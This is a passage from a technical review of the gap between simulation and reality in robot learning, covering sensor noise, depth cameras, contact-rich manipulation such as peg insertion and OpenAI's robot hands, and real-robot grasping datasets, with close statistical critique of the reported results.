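A sensor can also cause a steady error like Neuroflight's. If a drone's gyroscope reads 2 degrees per second too high, the controller will hold the drone 2 degrees per second below the rate the pilot asked for. An integral term can't correct this, because the measured error is zero.

### What can be wrong with a reading

A simple model of a sensor reading is

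reading = true value + bias + random noise

Random noise changes with each sensor reading, while bias stays the same, as when a joint's angle sensor has a slightly misplaced zero point. Bias that changes slowly is called drift, and gyroscopes are prone to it.

Sensors also lose data. A depth camera, which measures the distance to the surface shown in each pixel, often gets no reading at the edges of objects. The missing pixel may then appear as zero or as the maximum distance, and a policy can respond to either value as if it were a real measurement.

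Other readings, such as the exact velocity of the robot's body, exist only in simulation. The onboard software of the Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, doesn't provide this velocity, so Campanaro, De Martini and colleagues (*Roll-Drop*, 2023) trained a second network to estimate it from other readings. Their policy must also handle that network's errors.

### Why independent noise is not enough

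Many simulators add Gaussian noise of a fixed size to sensor readings, drawing a new random number from a bell curve for each reading. Tan and colleagues did this for Minitaur's tilt sensor, although they noted that real tilt sensors have bias as well as noise.

A policy with some memory can learn to cancel independent noise by averaging. If each reading has a typical error σ, the average of n readings has a typical error of σ/√n. When each error resembles the one before, with correlation ρ, the error of a long average is approximately

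(σ/√n) × √( (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) )

Suppose σ is 1 degree and the policy averages 100 readings. Independent noise leaves an error of 0.1 degrees, while noise with ρ = 0.9 leaves about 0.4. A constant bias of 1 degree stays at 1 degree however many readings the policy averages.

The difference between independent noise and a constant bias is larger when software adds up readings over time, for example to calculate tilt from a gyroscope. At 50 readings a second, independent noise of 0.5 degrees per second typically produces a tilt error of about 0.4 degrees after 30 seconds. A constant bias of the same size produces an error of 15 degrees, unless another sensor corrects it.

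A depth camera's errors also change as the robot moves, because they grow with distance. A stereo depth camera compares two views and calculates distance from d, the shift of a point between them:

z = fB / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. A small error δd in the shift changes the distance by about

δz ≈ (z² / fB) × δd

For a stereo camera with a focal length times baseline of 20 pixel-metres and a disparity error of 0.1 pixels, the depth error is 5 mm at 1 metre and 8 cm at 4 metres. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar errors, so a flat patch of floor can look like a bump. A policy trained with separate noise on each pixel has had no training on these false bumps and will probably step over them.

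*Now You See That* (2026) tries to reproduce these errors for a walking humanoid. It alters each simulated depth image in eight steps, which include noise that grows with the square of the distance, smooth patches of error, and missing pixels.

### Roll-Drop

Campanaro and colleagues developed Roll-Drop to avoid spending time measuring the noise of every sensor. While the simulated robot is gathering experience, Roll-Drop randomly switches off units inside the policy's network. It leaves the observations unchanged, although the name is sometimes taken to mean dropping them at random. Each of the 256 units in one layer has a 0.01% chance of being off at any step, which at 50 steps a second is about one unit every 0.8 seconds. This changes the command slightly and puts the robot in a state it would not otherwise have reached, and the policy learns to recover.

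The researchers tested the method in simulation by multiplying each reading by a random factor:

reading → reading × (1 + n·u)

where u is a fresh random number between −1 and 1, and n is the noise level. They ran each policy 100 times at each level, and counted a run as a success if the robot walked at least a metre without falling. At 25% noise, the Roll-Drop policy succeeded in about 80% of runs, while the alternatives fell below 40%. The alternatives didn't include a policy trained with ordinary sensor noise, which is the method Roll-Drop is meant to replace. The test also used independent noise, so it says little about bias, drift or missing data.

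On a real A1, the policy trained without any randomization failed three times in a minute and a half. The Roll-Drop policy ran for more than four minutes without failing.

This is a small test, but it isn't worthless. If both policies failed at the same constant rate, the chance that all three failures would fall in the first policy's share of the time is

(1.5 / 5.5)³ ≈ 0.02

The Roll-Drop policy was probably more reliable than the other one, but how reliable it was is much less certain. A robot that fails once every 80 seconds on average still has a 5% chance of lasting four minutes without failing. The test also compared only one policy of each kind, and another training run could have turned out differently.

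It also doesn't show that sensor noise caused the three failures. In a separate hardware test, Campanaro and colleagues trained two policies with a proportional gain (Kp) of 20 and ran them on the robot with a Kp of 15. The policy without randomization couldn't stand, while the Roll-Drop policy kept its balance. Since the gains are unrelated to the sensors, Roll-Drop may make a policy better at recovering from disturbances of any kind.

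Training diverged when the researchers raised the probability from 0.01% to 0.025%. *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025) points to a likely reason: the network that chose an action had some units off, but the network that learned from the action didn't, so the two could assign different likelihoods to the same action. The paper's method keeps the same units off in both stages and uses a rate of 10%.

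### Searching for objects in six homes

Real colour images differ from simulated ones in lighting, texture and detail, and no simple noise formula covers these differences. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) measured how much they matter when a robot has to find an object in an unfamiliar home. They tested three methods in six homes on a Stretch, a light wheeled robot with a colour and depth camera. They ran 60 episodes per method, for a total of about 45 hours of experiments.

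In each episode, the robot had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop. An episode counted as a success if the robot stopped within a metre of a suitable object after no more than 200 steps and 20 collisions.

The classical method builds a map from the depth images, marks the objects it recognises, and sends the robot to the nearest unexplored area. The modular method builds the same map but uses a network trained in simulation to decide where to look. It can learn, for instance, which parts of a home are likely to contain a couch. The end-to-end method uses a single policy to turn the camera images, the robot's position and the name of the target directly into movements.

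The classical method succeeded in 78% of simulated episodes and 80% of real ones, and the modular method in 81% and 90%. The paper reports that the end-to-end method fell from 77% to 23%. In the real homes, the classical method succeeded in 48 of 60 episodes, the modular method in 54 and the end-to-end method in 14, so the end-to-end method was clearly the worst. The modular method's lead over the classical one is less certain. In ten episodes, only one of these two methods succeeded, and in eight of those it was the modular method. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

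The 77% and 23% come from different end-to-end policies. Gervet and colleagues trained four versions and tried each in one real home and in a simulated copy of it, with ten episodes in each:

| Policy | Simulated benchmark | Simulated copy of the home | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, original version | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| With the real robot's camera settings | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| Also with object recognition trained on real photos | 61% | 60% | 10% |
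| Also without reinforcement learning | 48% | 50% | 30% |
| Modular | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% | 90% |

The version with the best real result succeeded 23% of the time across all six homes, down from 48% in simulation, a drop of 25 points rather than 54. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten attempts on the robot.

Gervet and colleagues conclude that choices that help in simulation often hurt performance on the robot. The order of the four versions fits this conclusion, but the evidence for that order is weak. Even the largest difference, none in ten versus three in ten, would arise by chance about 21% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

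"Navigating to Objects in the Real World" attributes the end-to-end failures mainly to the colour images. On a scale from 0 to 1, an object-recognition network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. The modular method's exploration network receives a map with 5 cm squares instead of images, and this map looks much the same in simulation and reality.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause. The end-to-end policy also had to learn memory and route planning, and it was trained on perfect depth readings but received noisy ones on the robot. A more direct test would give the end-to-end policy labelled images instead of colour ones, and the paper lists this as future work.

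The modular method failed six times in the real homes, and depth errors caused five of those failures. Depth noise, which can make an open doorway look blocked on the map, caused three, and reflections from a television caused two. The sixth failure was due to poor exploration. The simulator assumed perfect depth, so it could not have produced the five depth failures.

The simulated failures had different causes. In simulation, 18.6% of episodes failed. Object recognition caused failures in 10.1% of all episodes, errors in the simulated floor plan in 5.5% and poor exploration in 3.0%. Many of these failures came from flaws in the 3D scans of homes, which made objects hard to recognise or left passages too narrow. In the real homes, the modular method had no recognition failures, but the classical method, which used the same recognition network, had three. So recognition sometimes failed on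 real images, though less often than in simulation.

The modular method's simulated score also includes a correction. In 157 of 1,093 episodes, the robot reached an object of the right kind that nobody had labelled, and the researchers counted these episodes as successes. Without them, the score would be 67% instead of 81%. The paper describes this correction only for the modular method, so the three methods' similar simulated scores are harder to interpret.

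*Navigating to Objects Specified by Images* (Krantz, Gervet and Yadav, 2023) describes a later modular system that searches for an object shown in a photograph. The system succeeded in 88% of real trials across a home and an office, compared with 56% on a simulated benchmark. The real and simulated trials differed, but the result is more evidence that a modular system can transfer well.

### Depth cameras outdoors

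Walking robots often use depth images, which avoid the differences in colour and texture between simulated and real images. In *DAWN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well a four-legged Unitree Go1 copes with depth errors on stairs, gaps and steps. They turned off the camera's built-in filters, so the policy received the raw image.

They compared three ways of training. One policy trained on perfect depth images, and another on images with simulated errors. These errors included 1 cm of random noise, scattered false points, and up to a 60% chance of losing pixels at sharp edges. The third policy, DAWN, also had to reconstruct the perfect image from the faulty one:

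reconstruction error = ‖ D(E(faulty image)) − perfect image ‖²

Here the network E compresses the image and the network D rebuilds it. To keep this error small, E has to retain the shape of the ground and discard the noise. A second training term pushes E toward similar outputs for the perfect and faulty versions of a scene. This training has to happen in simulation, because a real camera provides no perfect copy.

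Indoors, all three policies succeeded in at least 90% of trials. Outdoors, they differed on the hardest obstacles:

| Obstacle | Trained on perfect images | Trained on faulty images | DAWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 cm stairs | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 70 cm gap | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 45 cm step | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Across the three obstacles, DAWN succeeded in 21 of 30 trials and the policy trained on perfect images in 14 of 30. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 12% of the time. The simulated results also favor DAWN, since doubling the noise lowered its success rate by 6.5 percentage points and the other policy's by 17.5. Together, these results suggest that DAWN probably has a real advantage, but there were too few trials to establish its size.

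Choi and colleagues attribute the outdoor failures to sunlight, which interferes with the camera's infrared light, and to different surface materials. They didn't test the two causes separately, and outdoor surfaces can also change how well a foot grips.

### Losing the camera or the robot's position

If a camera fails completely, a robot can still sense the ground through its joints and tilt sensors. *CAP* (2026) trains a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid to use both depth images and body sensors. During training, the simulator corrupts the depth images and sometimes erases or scrambles the information the policy extracts from them, so the policy can't rely on vision alone.

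On the real robot, this policy completed 20 of 20 trials with a clear camera and 19 of 20 with the camera partly blocked. With the camera fully covered, it completed 5 of 20, all on stairs, where the robot can react after its foot touches a step. It failed every trial on a platform, a mixed course and a gap, where the robot is already falling by the time its foot has missed the far side.

*CAP* also compares this approach in simulation with a system that switches to a separate blind policy when the images look unreliable. With badly corrupted images, the switching system succeeded on 81% of stairs and never on platforms, gaps or hurdles, while CAP's policy succeeded at least 97% of the time on each. The switching system was at a disadvantage because it had trained with only ordinary sensor noise, but its failures still show that discarding partly useful images hurts performance.

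Errors in the robot's estimated position cause a different problem. Some walking robots combine laser scans into a map of the ground, and *CAP* notes that such maps are sensitive to drift. If the estimated heading is wrong by an angle θ, in radians, a point at distance r appears out of place by about

r × θ

If a robot's heading estimate is off by 2 degrees, it misplaces a stair edge 3 metres away by about 10 cm, a large part of a foot's length. A policy that reads the depth image directly avoids this error, because the image shows where the stair is relative to the camera. The homes study provides little evidence about position drift, since Stretch used a laser scanner to track its position. Outdoors, GPS adds errors when signals bounce off buildings, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators often omit these errors.

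### Choosing what the policy senses

If a task doesn't need an unreliable sensor, the simplest remedy is to remove it. Tan and colleagues gave Minitaur's policy only a few inputs so that it would have fewer simulator details to overfit. But a robot that must look ahead does much worse without a camera. In Choi and colleagues' simulated tests, a blind policy succeeded on 75% of stairs but only 26% of gaps and 36% of steps, compared with about 97% on each for DAWN.

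If the robot needs the sensor, a noise model that matches the device can help. Gervet and colleagues trained their end-to-end policy with a general-purpose depth-noise model, which made the real robot perform worse. They had no model for their camera, an Intel RealSense D435i. Choi and colleagues used the same camera with a noise model based on published measurements of the D435 series. Their two policies trained with it did at least as well outdoors as the one trained without it. They checked the model only by comparing images by eye, and left extending it to other cameras for future work.

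Maps and other simplified representations are a better choice when simulated images are unconvincing. Robots that used them were far more successful at finding objects than robots that used raw images, and an engineer can inspect a map to see why the robot failed. Engineers can also train the recognition network on real photographs while the rest of the system learns in simulation. However, errors in the depth readings carry over into the map, such as the falsely blocked doorways in the homes study. For grasping, some teams instead train the whole policy on real images.

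Body sensors are a useful backup to vision on ground the robot can safely discover by touch. *DPL* (2025) gives a humanoid this backup by adding reconstructed terrain to a policy with a blind backbone. At a gap or a high platform, the robot needs to stop when its vision fails, but a walking policy won't do that unless someone trains it to or adds a separate safety check.

A displaced camera may be harder to detect than a covered one. If a knock tilts the mount, the image is still sharp and complete, but every obstacle appears in the wrong place. *CAP* lists large shifts of this kind among the errors its method may not be able to correct.

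## Contact-rich manipulation: success rates in simulation and on the robot

Roboticists call tasks such as inserting, screwing and turning an object between the fingers contact-rich, because the result depends on the forces between touching surfaces. Simulators model those forces less accurately than they model an arm moving through free air. A camera that has shifted by a millimetre can also ruin an attempt to push a peg into a hole, though it makes little difference to a robot climbing stairs.

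### Why contact is hard to simulate

Friction has a threshold. In the usual model, two surfaces stick together as long as

sideways force ≤ μ × pressing force

where μ is the coefficient of friction. Above that limit they slip. Suppose two fingers hold a 78 g block, which weighs 0.77 newtons (N), by pressing on opposite sides with 0.6 N each. If μ is 0.7, the fingers can support 0.84 N and the block stays put. If μ is 0.6, they can support only 0.72 N and it falls. A small error in one parameter has turned a success into a failure. Real friction also changes with sliding speed, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that a contact can alternate between sticking, slipping and separating.

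Simulators simplify contact and friction to run quickly. Many reduce a patch of contact to a few points. Some also replace the circle of possible friction forces with a polygon, which is easier to compute. If the polygon is a square drawn inside the circle, friction is up to 29% too weak in some directions.

Real materials deform under pressure. A common substitute is to let rigid shapes overlap slightly and push them apart with a virtual spring and damper:

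contact force = k × overlap + d × rate of overlap

With a stiffness k of 50,000 N per metre, a steady push of 10 N produces an overlap of 0.2 mm. That hardly matters when a foot lands on the floor. But if a hole leaves only 0.1 mm of space around a peg, the simulated peg may squeeze past an edge that would stop a real one.

The simulator also calculates contact at intervals. With a time step of 8 ms, a fingertip moving at 25 cm per second travels 2 mm between calculations, so it may already be inside the object when the simulator detects the contact. Correcting this overlap can produce a force that would not occur on real hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues report that such approximations can result in spurious internal forces and unstable grasps.

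Policies can come to rely on errors in the simulator's contact physics. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), a study of robot arms trained on assembly tasks, reports that policies transferred better when they grasped a part cleanly and inserted it directly than when they exploited those physics. Its nut-and-bolt policy kept dropping the nut onto the bolt instead of seating it, and the nut flipped over each time.

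### How a small error becomes a jam

*Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) includes a task in which the robot inserts a 16 mm peg into a hole with about 0.1 mm of clearance all round. Unless a bevelled rim guides the peg, its centre has to be within 0.1 mm of the hole's centre. An error of a hundredth of a degree in a joint 60 cm away is enough to shift the peg by that much.

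Once inside, the peg can tilt only slightly. If c is the clearance on each side and h is the depth reached so far,

maximum tilt ≈ 2c / h

At a depth of 10 mm, this is 0.02 radians, or just over one degree. A peg tilted to the limit touches the hole at two points on opposite sides. If the peg has diameter D and

h < μ × D

the forces at those two points can press directly against each other, and the peg wedges. Pushing harder then only increases the friction. With μ = 0.3, a 16 mm peg can wedge at any depth up to 4.8 mm. Whether it does so depends on friction, the shape of the rim and how far the arm gives way, and the simulator only approximates each of these.

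In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a policy trained in simulation succeeded less often on the robot as clearances tightened, as expected. It completed 10 of 10 insertions with a clearance of 10 mm, 9 of 10 with 2 mm and 6 of 10 with 0.5 mm. If clearance had no effect, a difference as large as that between ten and six would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so these trials alone don't establish the trend. Across three assembly tasks, 18 of 60 runs failed. The robot ran out of time in six, dropped the object during insertion in five and while turning it in three, and lost track of the object's position in four. The paper attributes most failures to hidden views and inaccurate contact physics, but at least the four in which the robot lost track of the object were failures of perception.

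A policy can also work without an accurate position. *Blind Precise Assembly* (2026) describes a policy that uses no camera or force sensor. It presses the peg onto the surface near the hole and sweeps it about until it drops in, so position errors mostly add time. With no training on real data, it succeeded in 173 of 237 trials (73%) on the real arm. It did worse on a tighter fit, with 66% success at 0.5 mm per side, which is still five times looser than the 0.1 mm fit above.

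### OpenAI's block-turning hand

The best-documented early results come from OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which used a five-fingered Shadow Dexterous Hand, whose motors move the joints by pulling tendons. The policy had to turn a block on the palm to a random target orientation. Coming within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) counted as a success, and the policy then received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 successes.

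"Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation" (OpenAI, 2018) tested a simulation-trained policy that turned a block in a robot hand to match target orientations. Each trial counted consecutive successes, up to 50. With a motion-capture system tracking the block, the policy averaged 43.4 successes over 100 simulated trials (median 50) and 18.8 over ten real ones (median 13). With cameras in place of motion capture, it averaged 30.0 in simulation and 15.2 on the robot. An eight-sided prism, tracked by motion capture, was harder, with averages of 29.0 in simulation and 7.8 on the robot.

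The limit of 50 targets per trial makes the gap between simulation and the robot look smaller than it is. In the ten real trials with motion capture, the hand reached 188 targets and failed at nine, or about 4.6% of those it attempted. If the risk is the same at every target, the simulated average of 43.4 corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.6%. By this rough estimate, the real hand was eight times as likely to fail at each target. The risk wasn't constant, though, since the hand sometimes dropped the block soon after starting.

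To test what made transfer possible, the researchers removed groups of randomizations from training and ran the resulting policies on the hand, ten trials each:

| Training | Mean successes | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 18.8 | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical parameters | 3.5 | 2 |
| No added hardware effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| No randomization at all | 1.1 | 0 |

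Trials alternated between the five policies in case the hand changed during testing. This was a careful hardware ablation, though it tested only one policy per condition. Leaving sensor noise out of training made little difference with motion capture, because motion capture is so accurate. When the policy used cameras, leaving it out reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

The results in this table may reflect more than contact errors. The physical parameters included masses, damping and motor strength as well as friction. The added hardware effects included slack in the tendons, delays, imprecise movement and small random pushes on the block. Andrychowicz and colleagues name rigid contact and the missing tendons as known inaccuracies, but they didn't test either one separately.

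Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of computing) in the basic simulator and 100 years (50 hours of computing) with everything randomized.

Some failures occurred when the edge of the object caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have. The hand never achieved more than a few rotations with a sphere, perhaps because the team had not varied the simulator's settings for rolling. The most common failure was dropping the block while the wrist tilted down, and the joint that tilts the wrist was also the one that broke most often. A policy trained with that joint locked averaged 26.4 successes, though with ten trials per policy, the difference from the unlocked version could easily be chance.

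Breakages also made the results harder to compare, because repairs changed how the hand behaved and the researchers had to collect their main results at different times. Policies without memory averaged under 5 successes, against 18.8 for the policy with memory, but part of that difference may come from the state of the hand when each was tested.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

A year later, the same group ran its 2018 policy again, unchanged, on the real hand. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) report in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that the average had fallen from 18.8 successes to 4.0. In the meantime, the team had extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a wrist pulley and upgraded the devices that keep the tendons taut. The researchers presume that these changes, along with changes to the simulator, explain the drop, but they didn't reverse any of them to check.

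The remedy was automatic domain randomization. Training starts with a single simulated setting based on measurements of the hand. The algorithm then tests the policy at the edge of each parameter's range. It widens the range if the policy averages at least 20 successes there and narrows it if the average is 10 or fewer.

Two policies trained for about two weeks with identical settings, except that one used randomization ranges set by hand and the other used ranges set automatically. The policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation, with 42.5 successes against 40.5, but much worse on the real hand, with 2.7 against 13.3. The simulated test used the hand-set ranges, which favoured the policy trained on them. A policy trained for much longer with automatic ranges reached 46.7 successes in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand.

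The Rubik's Cube was difficult to model. The team built it from 26 rigid pieces, and with perfectly square edges the simulated cube locked up unless its faces lined up almost exactly. Bevelling the edges by 1.4 mm fixed this, as rounded corners do on a real cube. To reproduce a real cube's slight springiness, the researchers relied on the simulator letting shapes overlap, though the same approximation could spoil a tight insertion.

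An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to carry out the moves. For convenience, each trial started with a solved cube and the hand had to scramble it, which is equivalent to solving it. The sequence took 26 quarter turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, or 43 successes in a row. The researchers ran each policy ten times on the real hand:

| Policy | Mean successes | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
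|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, two weeks of training | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, longer training | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic, best policy | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Best policy, cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In all but the last row, the cube contained sensors that reported the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the full sequence. The sequence is about as long as the hardest scramble requires, so the hand would probably solve a typical scramble more often than two times in ten. One of the best policy's eight failed trials stopped one move short. Even a system that succeeds at 96.3% of its moves will complete 43 in a row only about 20% of the time. These results come only from hardware, so they don't measure the gap between simulation and the robot for the cube.

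The clearest evidence of a specific cause concerns the hand. On the real hand, the two outer joints of each finger bend one after the other, whereas the old simulator moved them together. Akkaya and colleagues added the missing tendon to the simulator and made other adjustments to match recorded movements. In ten real trials each, using a simplified cube that could move in only two ways, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 rotations and one trained in the new simulator averaged 14.3. Because the tendon and the other adjustments were introduced together, this comparison can't separate their effects, but both corrected the hand's movement rather than its contact with the cube.

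### Simulated and real rates side by side

Simulation is still the main way to train robot hands to turn objects, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey. *DeXtreme* (2022) moved OpenAI's block task from an enclosed cage to an open laboratory and still measured consecutive successes. Other teams add some real data. The survey describes a pen-spinning policy trained in simulation and then on fewer than 50 real examples.

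Two more recent projects report simulated and real results for the same policies. In *SimRetract* (2026), a robot takes over a retractor, the instrument that holds a surgical wound open. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) matches simulated and real runs of general-purpose robot policies on tasks such as putting objects in a bin. The table sets them beside OpenAI's results:

| Task | Simulated | Real | Trials | Stated cause of the gap | Causal evidence |
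|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a block (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | 43.4 successes | 18.8 | 100 simulated, 10 real | Missing tendons, rigid contact and other omissions | Hardware ablation of randomization; none for contact alone |
| Turning a block, hand-set ranges (Akkaya and colleagues) | 42.5 successes | 2.7 | 500 simulated, 10 real | Ranges not retuned after the hardware changed | Wider ranges helped on hardware; the link to the changes is conjecture |
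| Grasping a retractor, SmolVLA policy (*SimRetract*) | 80% | 74% | 50 real | Seven misses from interference, six to the side | Failures sorted by type; causes not tested |
| Grasping a retractor, ACT policy (*SimRetract*) | 52% | 48% | 50 real | Mostly misses to the side | Failures sorted by type; causes not tested |
| Putting one object in a bin, GR00T N1.7 policy (*SO-101 Bench*) | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 9 pairs | Real bin much lighter, so easier to knock away | Known mismatch; effect not tested |

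The bin result is an extreme case from a larger comparison. Every policy in *SO-101 Bench* did better in simulation than on the robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 matched pairs the policy succeeded in simulation and failed on the robot, and in 10 the reverse happened. The light bin is a plausible explanation, which anyone could test by putting a weight in the real bin. But the simulation also shrank many of the larger objects to between 0.7 and 0.9 of their real size, which may have made them easier to handle.

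*SO-101 Bench* advises treating simulated success rates as an upper limit and trusting simulated comparisons between policies. Trusting those comparisons is risky when the policies were trained in the same simulator. Simulation ranked OpenAI's two-week policies in the wrong order because one of them relied more on conditions that the real hand didn't reproduce.

Papers also tend to attribute a drop in success to physics when the task has changed too. *SPARR* (2026) reports that simulation-trained policies succeeded in 40–70% of attempts at three real assembly tasks, and says that differences in dynamics reduced their performance. But those policies had trained on other parts. The policy for a 12 mm rectangular peg had trained on a 10 mm round peg, which never needs to be rotated into alignment. Further training on the real robot taught the missing rotation and, across the three tasks, raised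 success by about 75% relative to the starting rates. Some of that improvement came from learning a new task, so it can't be used to measure the reality gap.

### When the success test is wrong

A trial counted as a success in simulation may not be a real success. The simulator records the exact position of every part, so the easiest test is whether a part has reached its target. The peg-insertion study described earlier counts a simulated assembly as successful if the part ends up close enough to the target pose, but on hardware its researchers also checked the contact. *Visual-Tactile Peg-in-Hole Assembly Learning from Peg-out-of-Hole Disassembly* (2026) counts a real insertion as successful once the peg is more than 1 cm deep.

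A test that checks only depth can count a failed assembly as a success. A nut may sit crookedly on a bolt at roughly the right height without engaging the thread, and it will come off at the first pull. In a simulator, a part may reach the right depth by overlapping the wall of the hole. If the reward uses the same test, the policy can learn to produce these false successes, and its simulated success rate may rise while it gets worse at the actual task.

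*SimRetract* shows that success rates can depend heavily on whether the test is grasping the retractor or keeping hold of it. Its SmolVLA policy's grasp rate fell only slightly, from 80% in simulation to 74% on the robot, but the robot kept hold of the retractor in only 54% of the real trials. The ACT policy grasped it in 24 of 50 trials and kept hold of it in 8. A simulator that ended each run at the grasp would not have shown that this policy lost its hold after two thirds of its grasps.

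In *CoRMA* (2026), the robot probes the part after each insertion to check that the assembly holds, and only a verified insertion counts as a success. By this test, the policy succeeded in 65% of real attempts to mesh a gear, 50% of peg insertions and 16 of 27 attempts to thread a nut. An earlier method, FORGE, succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts to thread the nut. An unverified count would help explain that result by showing whether FORGE placed the nut without threading it or never got that far. *CoRMA* calculates the performance gap by comparing verified real success with simulated success. If the simulated runs had no equivalent probe, part of that gap comes from the stricter test on the robot.

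Smaller choices also affect the comparison. The peg-insertion study averages its simulated results over three training runs but tests only the run with the best simulated score on hardware. This can make the transfer look better than it would for a typical run. *A Balanced Data Diet* reports first-try success separately from eventual success, and doesn't count a new grasp as a retry if it happens before the first insertion attempt. The protocol it adapted counts every new grasp as a retry, so first-try rates from the two aren't directly comparable.

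### Where the robot did as well as the simulator

Some contact tasks transfer with little or no loss. In *Force-Driven Hook Disassembly via Constraint-Aware Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot pulled a star-shaped peg out of its hole in 20 of 20 real trials without further training. The peg moved jerkily, reversing direction about 49 times in an average of two seconds, and less than half of its movement was useful progress. But the hole guided the peg throughout, and the controller let the arm give way like a spring instead of forcing a path. The peg started in the hole, so the robot never had to find the hole, and training had included the same type of constraint.

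*SimRetract*'s grasping results were nearly as close, with drops of six and four points. Grasping the retractor involves a single contact, so an error has little time to grow, whereas OpenAI's hand had to control a loose object through dozens of grip changes. In the visual-tactile study, the average success rate also dropped only slightly, to 72.1%, but training included 20 real demonstrations for each familiar object.

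Transfer is also easier when the real surroundings behave as simply as the simulated ones. *A Balanced Data Diet* trained its policies with target parts that could not move. On the real table, the researchers had to fasten the board down with adhesive strips, because otherwise it shifted on contact and the insertion failed. If the stated cause is right, the bin in *SO-101 Bench*, which was not fastened down, caused a similar problem.

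## Why camera-based grasping moved to real-robot data

Between 2015 and 2018, several of the best-known camera-based grasping systems learned mainly from attempts on real robots, in some cases hundreds of thousands of them. They did so even though inaccurate contact physics should do less harm in picking an object out of a bin than in threading a nut, which involves much more complex contact. The usual explanation is that simulated images looked too different from real ones. Experiments from those years support much of this explanation, but also suggest that simulation could have replaced most of the real attempts.

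### An early test with a real camera

In *Towards Vision-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Control*, Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2015) tried a task easier than grasping. One arm of a Baxter, a two-armed research robot, had to bring its tip within 16 cm of a target. Only three joints moved, all in one vertical plane, so the simulator was just a flat drawing of the arm. The policy was a deep Q network, the kind of neural network that had recently learned to play Atari video games from screen images. It took the picture as input and either turned one joint slightly or held it still.

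In simulation, the policy reached the target in about half of 200 attempts. The researchers then pointed a camera at the real arm, hung a white sheet behind the arm, and adjusted the camera until its picture resembled the simulated one, but the arm never reached the target.

The researchers then read the joint angles from the real arm, rendered the matching simulated image, and gave the policy that image instead of the camera image. The policy still controlled the real arm, and its success rate returned to roughly the simulated level. Because the arm and the policy were the same in both tests, the images must have caused the failure. This is unusually direct evidence, although the paper gives no trial counts for either test.

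The simulated and real images may have differed in more than the realism of the rendering. Zhang and colleagues list the camera's position, colours and distorted shapes as possible causes of the failure. The policy was also fragile in simulation, where its success rate fell to 11% when the arm started from random positions. The team had trained another policy on randomly shifted images but didn't test it with the camera. A slight misalignment might have made the tested policy fail even with perfect colours.

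### Learning from real attempts

Two months earlier, *Supersizing Self-supervision* (Pinto and Gupta, 2015) had reported the results of 700 hours of real grasping, so it wasn't a reaction to this failure. Pinto and Gupta mainly wanted an alternative to photographs in which people had marked where to grasp. People tend to mark a cup's handle, even though a robot could hold the cup in many other places. Pinto and Gupta also questioned how well simulators match the real world, and noted that methods based on an object's shape ignore how its weight is distributed.

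The researchers' Baxter robot chose a random point and angle, closed its gripper, lifted, and checked its force sensor to see whether it was holding anything. People only had to switch the robot on and put objects on the table. About 8% of the 40,287 random attempts succeeded. A network trained on these attempts learned to predict whether a grasp at the centre of a small image patch would succeed at each of 18 angles. When the network chose the grasps, 38% succeeded, and the researchers added those attempts to the training data.

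Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, collected real-robot data on a much larger scale at Google, with up to 14 arms working at once. Their system took a new image and chose a new movement two to five times a second, so it could correct a miss on the way down. The test objects included staplers, sticky notes, and soft and translucent items. The system failed in 20 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for a version that took only one image per attempt. When the robot had to empty a bin, training the network on all of the data instead of roughly the first eighth cut failures from 47.5% of attempts to 17.5%.

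Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, replaced this prediction of a single grasp with reinforcement learning. Their network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards

reward now + γ × best Q in the next state

The robot received a reward of 1 for lifting an object and lost 0.05 for each extra step. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a push would guarantee a successful lift on the next step. Ignoring the step penalty, the push is worth 0.9 and an immediate grasp with a 50% chance of success is worth 0.5, so the robot pushes first. The trained policy similarly separated blocks before picking one up and knocked over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip.

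To choose an action, the program scores 64 random movements, keeps the best six, and draws 64 more from the region around them. After training on 580,000 attempts, the policy grasped new objects 87% of the time. Training on another 28,000 attempts, which the policy made as it improved, raised the success rate to 96%.

| Real-robot collection | Robots | Duration | Attempts | Success on new objects |
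|---|---|---|---|---|
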